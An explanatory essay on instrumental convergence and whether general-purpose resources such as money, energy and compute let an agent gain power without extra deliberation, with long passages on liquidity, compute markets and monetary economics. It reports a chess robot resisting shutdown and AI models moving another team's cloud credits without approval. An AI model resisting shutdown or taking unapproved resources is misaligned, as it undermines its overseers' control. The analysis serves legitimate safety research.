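# General-purpose resources and postponed choice: gaining power without having more to decide now

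## Power, options and the cost of choosing

An agent can acquire money, energy or computing capacity first and decide later how to use it. Economists have long studied this property of money, and it also matters in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Power gives an agent more options, but comparing options takes effort. If every gain in power brought a matching increase in options to compare, more power would sometimes not be worth having. General-purpose resources, which help with a wide range of ends, may avoid this problem, because they can increase the number of things an agent could do much faster than the number it has to consider now.

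The question comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would resist being switched off, since it can't play chess when it is off. It would also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and gave its usual statement, which is that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

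Power is not on that list, though later writers added it or treated everything on the list as a form of power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, held that power helps with accomplishing objectives almost by definition, and suggested that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". Talking about options is appealing because an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can still ask how many different things the agent could bring about.

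Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this exact. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they defined the power of a state *s* as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *R* is a set of rewards drawn at random, to represent uncertainty about the agent's goal. *V\** is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if *R* is its goal, with later rewards discounted at the rate *γ*. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches one. Power is roughly how well the agent could do on average across many possible goals. If each state's reward is a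 random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has power 2/3, and with *n* such options the power is *n*/(*n*+1). More options mean more power, though each new one adds less than the last. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

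### What a longer menu costs

The symbol *V\** stands for the reward of the best available course of action, and the formula does not account for the effort of finding it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow pointed to this effort in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024).

Gallow's objection is a dilemma about how to define "power." If it means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, then power is trivially worth having, as cost-free birthday candles are, and nothing interesting follows about what a powerful AI would do. If it means having more options, as it does for Turner and colleagues, then the claim that power is worth having is substantive but may be false, because a larger menu brings larger costs of deliberation. As Gallow puts it, "It's not irrational to want to select from a curated list." He adds that having a larger menu than other people can breed resentment and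 competition, a separate problem that easier deliberation would not remove.

Gallow discusses the point about deliberation only briefly, so a numerical example may help. If rewards are random as before and looking at each option reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, an agent that looks at *n* options and takes the best can expect *n*/(*n*+1) − *n*/100. This peaks at 0.81 with nine options. With 99 options, the best is worth 0.99 on average, but looking at them all subtracts 0.99, leaving an expected net reward of zero. An agent that had to look at every option offered would do better with nine picked at random from the 99, and better still if someone who knew its tastes picked them.

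Bostrom's account is consistent with this. He allowed that an agent may tolerate some incoherence in its beliefs to save cognitive effort, and may prefer to know less when knowledge takes up time or storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself there for life, and digests part of its own brain.

The objection depends on deliberation taking effort. When it takes none, Gallow's results favour keeping options open. He describes a game in which an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. An agent with randomly drawn desires will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is worth taking only if it beats every later one. With ten prizes and no reason to expect any to be better than another, the chance of that is one in ten. His model doesn't include the effort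 of comparing the prizes. Once that effort is counted, an agent has one reason to want more options and another to want fewer, and which is stronger depends largely on how fast the effort of choosing rises with the number of options.

### Ten credits or twenty

The agent in the calculation above had to consider everything available to it, which real agents rarely do. An *option* is a course of action an agent could take. The *menu* is all the options open to it at a given time, whether or not it considers them. The *deliberation set* is the options it actually evaluates at that time, usually a small part of the menu, and the *deliberation cost* is the time, effort or computation that evaluating them takes. In Gallow's objection, a larger menu leads to a larger deliberation cost, but this follows only if the deliberation set grows with the menu.

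Having more resources can make choosing take longer. If a shop sells ten goods at one credit each, and an agent may buy any number of each and keep the change, the agent can afford 184,756 different bundles with 10 credits and 30,045,015 with 20. (Counting unspent credits as an eleventh good, the number of bundles for *m* credits is the number of ways to divide *m* among eleven goods, which is the binomial coefficient *m*+10 choose 10.) At one second per bundle, the agent would need a little over two days to consider every bundle it could afford with 10 credits, and most of a year with 20.

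If the agent is offered an account with 20 credits or one with 10, it has only one comparison to make. It can see, without considering any particular good, that 20 credits will buy anything 10 credits will buy and leave 10 over. Taking the larger account gives it a future menu about 163 times larger than the smaller account would, but its current deliberation set has only two members.

The agent has less to decide now because of *postponed choice*, which means acquiring or keeping a resource now and deciding its use later. If the shop required the agent to place its order when it picks an account, the agent would have to think about which bundle it would buy with each account to know how much better the larger one is.

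The example favors postponement in two ways. First, the credits are free, so the agent only needs to know that 20 is better than 10. If the extra ten took an afternoon's work to earn, the agent would also need some idea of *how much* better 20 is, which depends on what the credits would go towards. Second, the credits are no use until the agent spends them, and it then has to choose among 30 million bundles.

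### The postponement argument

The reply to Gallow that the example suggests has four premises.

1. Generality: an agent can hold much of its power in general-purpose form.
2. Ranking: it can tell that a larger holding is better than a smaller one, and roughly by how much, without listing the uses of either.
3. Holding: keeping the resource calls for few decisions.
4. Postponement: deciding on a use later costs no more thinking than deciding now, or repays the extra.

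If all four premises are true, gaining power need not enlarge the deliberation set in proportion. The set can still grow, as it does when people come into money and think about more things than they used to. The conclusion also allows for kinds of power that bring their own decisions with them, such as a ministerial post, which gives a new minister more options but also many matters to decide immediately.

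This argument is a reconstruction. It combines ideas from monetary economics, the theory of option value and formal models of costly thinking, which neither Gallow nor the writers he was answering put together in this way. It answers one objection and cannot prove that any agent will seek power. Gallow notes that even if more power is always worth having, getting it may not be worth the trouble. Being a billionaire might well serve his ends, but he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that something would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. The postponement argument bears directly on the first claim and affects the other two only by removing one possible drawback of power.

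Experiments can measure how often AI agents seek such means. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) judged the conceptual case strong and the empirical evidence weak. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten AI models realistic computing tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as moving another team's cloud credits without the required approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the honest route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Some of these shortcuts are closer to ordinary rule-breaking than to power-seeking. The experiment also did not vary how much the models had to think about, so it does not test Gallow's objection.

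Of the four premises, generality has the most support in the literature on AI. Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology could use time, space, matter and free energy for almost any goal, for example by running itself faster or building backups and defences. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, and names money, energy and compute (computing capacity) as all-purpose resources. He concedes that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose they help with *any* end. Bostrom's proviso about mature technology matters too, since matter is a general-purpose resource only for an agent that knows how to use it.

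Ranking holdings is easy in the shop because the larger account contains the smaller one. It gets harder when the agent has to give something up for the larger holding, or choose between unlike holdings such as 20 credits and a month of computing time. An agent can plausibly keep an account balance without deciding how to use it, but this is much less plausible for twenty crates of fruit, which it has to decide about within the week.

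The argument depends mostly on Postponement. The agent with 20 credits did very little thinking when it chose its account, but if it must later work through all 30 million bundles, it has only delayed the work. The premise holds only if something has changed in the meantime. The agent may have learned that it needs only two of the ten goods, which leaves just 231 possible bundles. Or it may have a way of shopping that never required going through the bundles, though such an agent could perhaps have ordered just as easily on the first day.

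## What makes a resource general-purpose

Money is the usual example of a general-purpose resource, but it is slightly misleading because it combines five properties that most other resources have only in part.

A resource is *fungible* if its units can replace one another without loss, as one dollar can replace another. It is *liquid* if its owner can quickly exchange it for other things with little loss of value. It is *divisible* if a fraction of it is worth about that fraction of the whole, and *storable* if it keeps over time. Its *breadth of use* is the range of ends it helps with, directly or through what it can buy.

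Resources often have some of these properties but not others. Standing tickets for tonight's concert are fungible and may be easy to sell this afternoon, but they have only one use and will be worthless tomorrow. Farmland lasts for centuries but can take months to sell. Electricity is fungible, divisible and useful for many purposes, but it is hard to store.

Postponed choice depends most on storability, which lets the agent wait, and breadth, which gives it a range of uses to choose from later. Fungibility and divisibility let it treat the holding as a single quantity instead of many things with separate uses. Liquidity can substitute for breadth. A warehouse of copper wire has few uses, but as long as there are ready buyers, its owner can trade it for almost anything money can buy.

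### Easy to sell, or steady in value

Economists disagree about what liquidity is. In his *Treatise on Money* (1930), John Maynard Keynes defined liquid assets as those "more certainly realisable at short notice without loss" than others. The economist John Hicks thought this definition contained too many attributes to be workable, according to Kapur's *Liquidity Preference and Information* (2010). If one asset sells quickly at an uncertain price and another sells slowly at a certain price, the definition does not settle which is more liquid.

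Measuring speed alone has problems too. The economists Lippman and McCall proposed measuring an asset's liquidity by the expected time to sell it under the best selling policy. Kapur points out that an asset can become *more* liquid by this measure when looking for buyers costs more, because the owner then stops looking sooner and accepts a lower price.

Hayes, in *The Liquidity of Money*, describes how later economists in Keynes's tradition disagreed about what liquidity is. For Paul Davidson, it is mainly a matter of low transaction costs in a well-organised market. Hyman Minsky identified it with convertibility into money, which people need to meet debts and other payments. Victoria Chick stressed uncertainty about the price at the time of sale. Hayes himself defines liquidity as the degree to which an asset's value, measured in consumer goods, is independent of changes in long-term expectations,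 a definition that doesn't include ease of sale.

Hayes draws support from Keynes's suggestion, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, that in some historical settings the wealthy saw land as highly liquid. Speed of sale can't have been the reason, since land was slow to sell. Company shares are the opposite case, since an owner can sell them in seconds, but the price may have halved since last year.

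An agent that means to decide later needs a resource that is both easy to sell and steady in value, because it will want to exchange the resource at some unknown date for a predictable amount. Houses do badly on both counts, as Kapur notes. Buyers are hard to find quickly, and prices tend to be low when owners need to sell. An asset that is easy to sell but unsteady in value, such as shares, can also bring back some of the decisions that postponement should avoid, because its owner has a reason to consider each day whether to sell.

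Kapur's own model defines liquidity by what the owner can do next. If *B(a)* is the set of choices open to an agent after an initial choice *a*, then *a* is at least as liquid as another initial choice *a′* when

$$B(a') \subseteq B(a)$$

Cash can be exchanged for a factory next year, but a factory that nobody will buy can't be exchanged for anything. The definition leaves many pairs unranked, such as two different factories that their owners can't sell. It also implies that a more liquid holding gives its owner a longer menu of future options. Gallow's worry about long menus therefore applies to liquid wealth as much as to any other kind of power, unless the agent can put off considering those options.

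### Money, office and other kinds of power

The scores below are rough judgements for a modern economy with working markets. Only money does well on all five properties.

| Resource | Fungibility | Liquidity | Divisibility | Storability | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High: any dollar will do | High: sellers take it at once | High: it splits into cents | High, though inflation erodes it | High, but only through exchange |
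| Energy | High within one form, lower between forms: turning heat into electricity wastes some | Medium: markets are large, but electricity needs a grid to reach buyers | High: users can draw as little as they like | Mixed: fuel keeps well, electricity needs batteries or the like | High: every physical process needs some |
| Compute | Medium: chips of one model are alike, but models, locations and connections differ | Low to medium: most sales are private deals | High for small jobs, lower for those that need many linked chips at once | Low: idle hours are gone for good, and chips age | High for work on information, low for other work |
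| Data | Low: a second copy of a record adds nothing | Low: buyers struggle to judge data before seeing it | Medium: a sample has some value, but some patterns show only in the whole | Medium: files keep, but their contents go out of date | Varies: a map has many uses, one shop's sales records few |
| Reputation | Low: a good name as a surgeon doesn't help a plumber | Low: the holder can profit from it but can't hand it over | Low: nobody can spend a measured tenth of it | Medium: it can last decades or end in a day | Medium: it helps wherever people know of it and their trust matters |
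| Political office | Low: each post has its own powers | Low: selling it is generally a crime | Low: holders can delegate tasks but not sell shares | Low: terms end, and unused days don't carry over | Medium: it helps with public aims and hinders many private ones |

Political office is the least general-purpose of these resources, although a president is among the most powerful people alive. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) helps explain this by distinguishing three notions of power. *Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including the ability to direct other people. *Goal robust power* means being well placed to reach one's own goal however events turn out. *Goal agnostic power* means being well placed to reach a wide variety of goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

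In one example of goal robust power, two people are on their way to an airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. Her only goal is to reach the airport, so it makes no difference to her that the money could also buy a coat. But she doesn't know what will go wrong on the way, and the money saves her from making a separate plan for each possible mishap. A general-purpose resource can therefore reduce deliberation even for an agent with a single narrow goal.

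In Levinstein and Rushing's view, the president of the United States has more resource control power than anyone else but only some goal agnostic power. The job would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. They expect that the overwhelming majority of people would take an easy $10 million, while many would actively avoid becoming president. They cite no survey, but the guess is plausible. One reason is that a president, like a minister, has to make the decisions that come with the job, while someone who receives money can decide later how to use it.

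The premise of generality has limits. Some of the greatest power people have, such as command of an army or authority over a ministry, comes only with an office. Money can buy it only in part and often illegally, so an agent that wanted such power could not hold it in general-purpose form.

Even money isn't useful for every goal. Levinstein and Rushing note that it does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. They suggest that a great mathematician would cross the street for $10 million but might not spend much of her life getting rich. They consider survival more general than money, since an agent that no longer exists can't pursue any goal. Usefulness also depends on ability. A car is much more useful for getting to work on time if you can drive.

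In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described all-purpose means that he called "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else they want. His list included rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and self-respect. Most of these have great breadth but no liquidity, since people can't sell their self-respect or save up unused freedom of speech.

### Compute by the hour

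Tarsney groups compute with money and energy as an all-purpose resource, which is fair as far as its range of uses goes. The same chips can train a language model one week and forecast the weather the next. A $500 billion financing package that the chipmaker Nvidia arranged for data centres in 2026 depends on this versatility. It includes a guarantee that ageing chips will keep some resale value. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Agora*, explain that the guarantee assumes another customer or operator can take over the hardware when the first one's needs change.

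Compute differs from money most in that it can't be stored. A thousand chips provide 8.76 million chip-hours a year, but the owner can't save idle hours from a quiet month for a busy one. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved compute as a claim on a good that nobody can store and that becomes obsolete on a known hardware schedule. New generations of chips arrive every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), so a contract to deliver chips in a year could deliver obsolete ones. If a chip is worth running for four years, leaving it idle for a month wastes about 2% of its working life. It probably wastes more than 2% of the chip's value, because the early hours, before better chips arrive, are worth the most.

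Someone who has $10 million in a bank account and does nothing for a month still has about $10 million. The owner of $10 million worth of chips has to keep them busy or lose some of their value, which means repeatedly deciding what to run, for whom, and which jobs to delay for more urgent ones. The owner can reduce these decisions by letting a scheduling program follow a fixed rule, or by leasing the chips out for a year. But a lease exchanges the compute for money, and the owner can't use the chips for anything else until it ends.

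Unlike a dollar, an hour of compute is not a standard quantity. McDougall and colleagues ran eight language models on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips and measured how heavily each job used the chips' arithmetic units, their memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves to and from memory) and the links between chips. Jobs differed by up to 45 times in their use of a single one of these resources. Even one model's demands change as it runs. Reading a long prompt works the arithmetic units hard and barely uses the memory bandwidth, while writing the answer is limited by memory bandwidth and leaves the arithmetic units almost idle. A system called Splitwise already runs these two phases on different machines.

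Training a large model also depends on fast links between chips, which have to keep exchanging results. A thousand chips in one building may therefore be worth far more to a company that trains models than the same thousand chips spread over ten cities. The difference may hardly matter to a company that only uses small models to answer users' questions.

Several organisations have tried to define a common unit of computing. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a unit equal to one hour of Nvidia's H100 chip at 16-bit precision, with preset coefficients for converting other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers by a unit of about 1.1 quintillion 16-bit operations, equal to 312 trillion a second for one hour. Such units make bills easier to compare. But if a new chip doubles arithmetic speed and increases memory bandwidth by only 50%, no single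 coefficient can be right for every job.

The market for compute has had similar trouble. The Economist's *How to turn compute into a financial asset* (2026) describes the Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, which opened in 2014 so that firms could trade spare computing power. It didn't scale well, and its chief executive blamed the difficulty of standardising processors and the expense of integrating different kinds of cloud capacity. Buying compute was still clumsy eleven years later, when an AI company's chief operating officer would call a provider and ask for a price, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025).

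The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures markets in the United States. In August 2026, its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* gave the preliminary view that compute may not yet be fungible, standardised or liquid enough to resemble the commodities that usually underlie such markets. Buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private, and prices vary greatly with the provider, the region and the form of contract. The market is still large, with one estimate quoted by the CFTC valuing the services from installed AI compute at $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year.

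The CFTC was responding to plans for compute futures, contracts that let buyers and sellers fix a price for a later date. CME Group (2026), an American exchange operator, had announced two contracts, one based on a month's rent of an H100 and the other on that of the newer B200. The separate contracts suggest that traders don't treat an hour on one chip as worth a fixed multiple of an hour on the other. CME planned to start trading on 5 October, but *CME on Track for Record Year* (Basar, 2026) reported on 23 October that CME's chief executive was still hoping for approval. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that he had earlier complained about the length of the review, even though the exchange Kalshi already offered a similar product.

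Futures would make it somewhat easier to postpone decisions about compute. The CFTC expects most early contracts to pay out in cash because delivering compute would be difficult. A holder would therefore be protected against rising rents but would still have to find suitable chips. Axios' *The push to create a futures market for AI compute* (2026) reports that a start-up working with the economist Paul Milgrom is trying combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid for packages that might combine particular chips, places and dates. The packages allow for the differences between chips, but bidders have to work out what various packages are worth to them, which is much of the thinking that a general-purpose resource should save.

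An agent that expects to need compute but doesn't yet know how it will use it may do better to hold money and rent compute later. The risk is that compute will cost more by then. According to *AI Token Futures Market*, the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage.

### Other people's acceptance

Keynes observed that money is useful only for what it can be exchanged for. It is therefore general-purpose only while other people accept it. They may stop accepting it because prices are rising too fast, or they may refuse one particular holder, as when a bank freezes an account. Keynes thought assets could be only more or less liquid, on a scale that changes with a society's practices and institutions.

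He also argued that a community as a whole can't be liquid. Each investor in a stock market believes he can get his money out, but, in a line Hayes quotes, "this cannot be true for all investors collectively". A shareholder can sell only if someone else buys, so trading shares in a factory doesn't turn the factory back into cash for the community. The community can only run the factory and use what it produces.

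Keynes was writing about investments there, and Hayes argues that money is different because, in a monetary economy, its value is the least sensitive to changes in expectations, and everyone can benefit from this at once. That seems right as long as most people leave most of their money unspent. If everyone tried to spend their savings in the same week, prices would rise or shelves would empty, because the shops would have no more goods than before. The agent with 20 credits could choose among 30 million bundles partly because other customers weren't buying the same goods. Someone with a small amount of money can usually ignore this limit, but an agent that owned a large share of all the money could not, because its own purchases would push prices up.

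An agent that nobody will trade with needs resources that are useful in themselves. Keynes's description of an economy without money suggests which ones. He wrote that equipment in such an economy differs in the variety of goods it can help make, how stable the value of those goods is, and how quickly it yields output that its owner can convert into another form. By these tests, a well-stocked machine shop is more general-purpose than a bottling plant. Energy and matter also do well, at least for an agent with the mature technology that Bostrom assumed. Compute would also remain useful if the agent could supply its own electricity and eventually its own chips.

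But an agent that can't trade would have more to think about. If it had money and could trade, it could order a ball bearing and leave the mining, smelting and grinding to people who already know how to do them. Instead it has to plan all of that work itself, and having iron ore and energy doesn't give it the knowledge it needs. The premise of generality can still hold for such an agent, since ore and energy have a great many uses, but turning them into anything takes far more deliberation than placing an order.

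Levinstein and Rushing point out that an AI system might begin with internet access but no physical presence or money, and might want people around to trade with. Money would be far more useful to such an AI than ore, but people could make that money useless by refusing to deal with the AI.

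## How money reduces the comparisons a trader must make

An agent that trades without money still has a lot to work out. In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), the economist William Stanley Jevons described a Paris opera singer, Mademoiselle Zélie, who gave a concert in the Society Islands for a third of the takings. Her share was three pigs, 23 turkeys, 44 chickens, 5,000 coconuts and a lot of fruit. It might have sold for 4,000 francs in Paris, but coins were scarce on the islands and she couldn't eat much of it herself. The fruit went to feed the pigs and poultry, whereas payment in coins would have needed no upkeep.

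Jevons argued that the main difficulty with barter is the need for a *double coincidence* of wants, in which each trader wants what the other is offering. A hunter with plenty of game may need ammunition, but the people who have ammunition may already have enough game. On some islands of the Malay Archipelago, the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had to strike a separate bargain for every dinner, and he went without if the fish seller didn't want what he had. Keeping a stock of knives, cloth, arrack and sago cakes helped, since the seller might want one of them.

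With money, the hunter can sell to anyone who wants game and buy from anyone who has ammunition. Jevons admitted that this looks like double the trouble, since it takes two exchanges instead of one. Ostroy and Starr (1990), in *The Transactions Role of Money*, set out an argument by the economist R. A. Jones that explains why two exchanges can still be quicker. Suppose the hunter meets traders at random. If 1% of them offer ammunition and, independently, 1% want game, then only one trader in 10,000 will do for a direct swap, and he can expect to need 10,000 meetings. If 10% of traders offer salt and 10% want it, he needs about 1,000 meetings to exchange his game for salt and another 1,000 to exchange the salt for ammunition. In general, going through a third good *k* is quicker than exchanging *i* for *j* directly when

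$$p_k > p_i + p_j$$

where each *p* is the share of traders who want, or offer, that good. In a later version of the model, by S. Oh, the traders can change their plans as they go, and their best policy is simple. They should accept the good they want, or any good that people trade more often than the one they are holding. Most indirect trade then ends up going through the most commonly traded good. Whether money really began this way is another matter, and *Barter Money and Commercial Arithmetic* disputes it, but barter is still a useful comparison.

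### Counting prices

Barter also makes it hard to know the terms of trade. In Jevons's example, people may know how much corn to give for beef, how much cheese for corn, and so on through eggs to flax, and still have to work out how much flax to give for beef. With *n* goods, the number of pairs, each with its own exchange ratio, is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If everyone quotes prices in one of the *n* goods, they need only *n* − 1 prices. For 100 goods, that means 99 prices instead of 4,950 exchange ratios between pairs. The saving grows with the number of goods, since there are *n*/2 times as many ratios as prices.

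This gain comes from having a *unit of account*, a good in which people state prices. Nobody has to own the unit or pay with it. Jevons noted that in Elizabethan England silver was the common measure of value, people made large payments in gold, and a law of 1576 made corn the standard for leases of certain college lands. But a unit of account doesn't solve the hunter's main problem. He may know that a deer and a box of ammunition are each worth 20 pounds of salt, and still find nobody with ammunition who wants a deer.

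The count also exaggerates what a single trader saves. A farmer who sells only corn needs just 99 ratios even under barter, one for each thing he could get for his corn, unless he wants to trade through a third good. A trader who knows the prices also still has most of the work of choosing to do. In the shop with ten goods at one credit each, an agent with 10 credits has to learn only ten prices, but it can afford 184,756 different bundles. It can check whether it can afford a bundle with one sum, but it still has to work out which bundle it prefers.

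In *Graphical Exchange Mechanisms*, Dubey, Sahi and Shubik (2015) compared ways of organising markets by both the number of exchanges and the difficulty of working out the terms. The difficulty depends on how many separate quantities, such as the amount of wheat on offer for salt, go into an exchange ratio. They proved that with more than three goods, exactly three ways of organising markets do best on these measures. For 100 goods, the worst cases are as follows.

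| How people can exchange goods | Exchanges needed to turn one good into another | Quantities that determine the exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Each good for money, and money for each good | 2 | 4 |
| Each good only for the next one in a ring | 99 | 2 |
| Every good directly for every other | 1 | 9,900 |

With a direct market for every pair of goods, a trade takes one exchange fewer than it does with money, but the terms are very hard to work out. In the ring, the terms are easy to work out, but getting from one good to another can take 99 exchanges. Money is the only arrangement of the three that keeps both the number of comparisons and the number of exchanges fixed as the number of goods grows.

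### Selling before choosing what to buy

To solve his main problem, the hunter needs a *medium of exchange*, something people accept in payment because they can pass it on. Jevons illustrated another use of it with a tailor who has a coat to sell. The coat is worth far more than the bread he needs, and he can't cut it up without ruining it. If he sells it for money, he can spend part of the price on bread, meat and fuel, and perhaps keep the rest until he decides what to buy.

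This works only because money lasts. As Ostroy and Starr point out, money that perished between the sale and the purchase could hardly separate the two.

*The Structure of Exchange in Barter and Monetary Economies* (Starr, 1972) uses an example with three traders and three equally priced goods. Suppose Ann has a cheese and wants apples, Ben has a bag of apples and wants bread, and Cara has a loaf and wants cheese. Between them they have everything they want, but no two of them can make a swap that suits both.

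Starr considered three conditions we might want trade to meet: everyone who receives goods pays the supplier with something of equal value; nobody takes goods they don't want or gives up goods they want; and everyone ends up with what they set out to get. He proved that at equilibrium prices, traders can always meet any two of these conditions, but often not all three. Ben could take Ann's cheese, which he doesn't want, and trade it to Cara for her loaf. Or all three could hand over their food for nothing, if they trusted each other. If they insist on being paid in goods they want, they can't trade at all.

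If Ann has a coin, she can buy Ben's apples with it. Ben can then buy Cara's loaf, and Cara can buy Ann's cheese. Everyone has then paid and has what they wanted, and Ann has her coin back. The coin is the only thing anyone accepted without wanting it for its own sake, and Starr exempts it from the second condition.

The cheese could have served the same purpose as the coin, and Starr asked why people shouldn't accept any good in payment. He thought the answer wasn't clear from a model like his, in which everyone knows all the prices and exchange costs nothing. One difference is that Ben can take the coin without knowing anything about Cara's tastes, but before he takes the cheese, he needs some reason to think he will meet someone who has bread and wants cheese.

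### Trading without a planner

Ostroy and Starr made this difference precise with a model in which equilibrium prices are already known and each household has already chosen what to buy and sell. Households meet in pairs, and each meets every other exactly once per *round*. They can't hand over goods they don't have or pay with a promise, and both sides of an exchange must give equal value. A trading rule is *decentralised* if what two households exchange depends only on prices, who they are, and what they each hold and still want.

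Ostroy and Starr proved that without money, no decentralised rule can guarantee that all households complete their plans in one round. The proof compares two economies that have some households in common. In one economy, these households must make exchanges that would stop people from completing their plans if made in the other, and the households can't tell from their own wants which economy they are in.

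A planner who knew everyone's wants could solve the problem. She would sort the households into chains like the one linking Ann, Ben and Cara, and tell any two members of a chain to swap their spare goods when they meet. Each swap breaks the chain into shorter ones, until everybody has what they want. With money, households don't need the planner. When two of them meet, each supplies what it can spare and the other wants, and money makes up any difference in value. This works in one round if every household starts with enough money for all its planned purchases. Ostroy and Starr say this assumption is too strong to describe a real economy, and offer a bank as an alternative. Households then need three rounds: one to borrow, one to trade and one to repay.

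Households can also manage without money or credit if they have enough time or large enough stocks of goods. If they accept all goods in payment, each round of trading meets at least half of the outstanding demand by value. Less than 0.1% is left after ten rounds, though they may never quite finish. Alternatively, one household with very large stocks of everything can act as a clearing house. Money therefore substitutes for time, stocks of goods and knowledge of other people's wants, but only substituting for that knowledge reduces how much a trader has to think about.

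Money also saves the seller from having to look into the buyer's past. Ostroy and Starr imagine a man who asks for a candy bar, saying he has just given someone else two bottles of wine. The seller can't check this. If the man had been paid for the wine, he could hand over some of the money, and the seller wouldn't need to check his story.

Norman (1987), in *A Theory of Monetary Exchange*, measured how much money simplifies trade by using computational complexity, which is how fast the work of arranging exchanges grows with the size of the economy. With *n* goods and *H* households, any method of exchange has a complexity of at least *nH*. Barter among many parties has a complexity equal to the smaller of *nH*² and *n*²*H*, and money reduces this to *nH*. For 100 goods and 1,000 households, the formulas give 10 million for barter and 100,000 for money. This hundredfold difference is only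 a rough guide, because the formulas describe rates of growth, not numbers of steps. By this measure, money does as well as a command system, which also has a complexity of *nH*.

### Judging what is on offer

In *The Uses of Money*, Brunner and Meltzer (1971) argued that when people know different things, money reduces the resources they use to acquire information and arrange chains of transactions. Suppose a potter wants a saddle but can only get one by trading her pots for wool, the wool for salt and the salt for the saddle. She has to learn what wool and salt are worth, how to judge their quality, and who will accept them. If customers pay her in money, she only has to learn about saddles.

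The economist Armen Alchian explained money entirely by the cost of judging quality. His argument, as described in Baird's *Alchian and Menger on Money* (2000), assumes that people have no trouble finding someone who wants what they have and has what they want. In Alchian's example, someone who knows nothing about diamonds will pay only 20% of their full value, because the cost of checking them uses up the rest. Someone who knows nothing about wheat will pay 60% of its value. If two such novices trade diamonds for wheat, the one who gives up the diamonds gets at most 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of their value. If she trades with a wheat expert instead and trusts his judgement of the wheat, she gets 19%.

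Suppose there is also a good that nearly everyone can judge, so that even a novice will pay 95% of its value. If novices use this good as money between the diamonds and the wheat, the seller's share falls to about 11%, because there is one more thing to check. Money helps only once there are specialist dealers. The seller can then sell her diamonds to a diamond expert for money and buy wheat from a wheat expert, keeping 76.5%. She needs money to use both experts because the diamond expert has no wheat that she would trust.

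Alchian's account comes closest to what Gallow means by deliberation cost, because checking a good's quality is part of evaluating an option. But in Alchian's account experts do the checking, so an agent that had money but no dealers it could trust would have to inspect the wheat itself.

Baird notes that Carl Menger, an earlier economist, made the opposite assumption, that people can judge all goods equally well but have trouble finding partners. Both problems are real, but their relative importance depends on how well markets work. *A Walrasian Theory of Money and Barter* illustrates Alchian's problem, the difficulty of judging goods, with a banana seller who may find it hard to judge apples offered in payment, and harder still to judge an Impressionist painting. Money is easy to recognise. Finding a partner, however, can get easier without money. Even in Jevons's day, people could find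 barter partners through a newspaper called *The Exchange and Mart*, in which one young lady offered a variety of old songs for a copy of *Middlemarch*.

But even a perfect version of *The Exchange and Mart* would work only for people who know what they want. The young lady had to name a book before anyone could answer her advertisement. If she had tired of her songs but not decided what to read next, she would have needed to sell them for money.

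### What the trader still has to decide

In these models, money mostly reduces the costs of getting something a trader has already chosen. None of the theories is about deciding what to buy. Ostroy and Starr's households choose their purchases before the first meeting, and Alchian's novice is sure that she wants wheat. Dubey and colleagues' results hold whatever the traders own or want. Ben still has to work out what he wants, even though he no longer has to think about what Cara wants.

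Money can even give people more to think about. Thornton, in *Money in a Theory of Exchange* (2000), argues that it frees resources that people would otherwise use up in trading and makes more exchanges worthwhile. Suppose our hunter visits a market with 100 stalls, and only two of the stallholders want game. With money he can choose among all 100 stalls instead of just those two. Gallow might like the shorter list that barter gives him, but it wasn't chosen to suit his tastes. Under barter he may also have to ask all 100 stallholders whether they want game, which money makes unnecessary. Whether money saves him thought overall therefore depends on how many stalls he then looks at.

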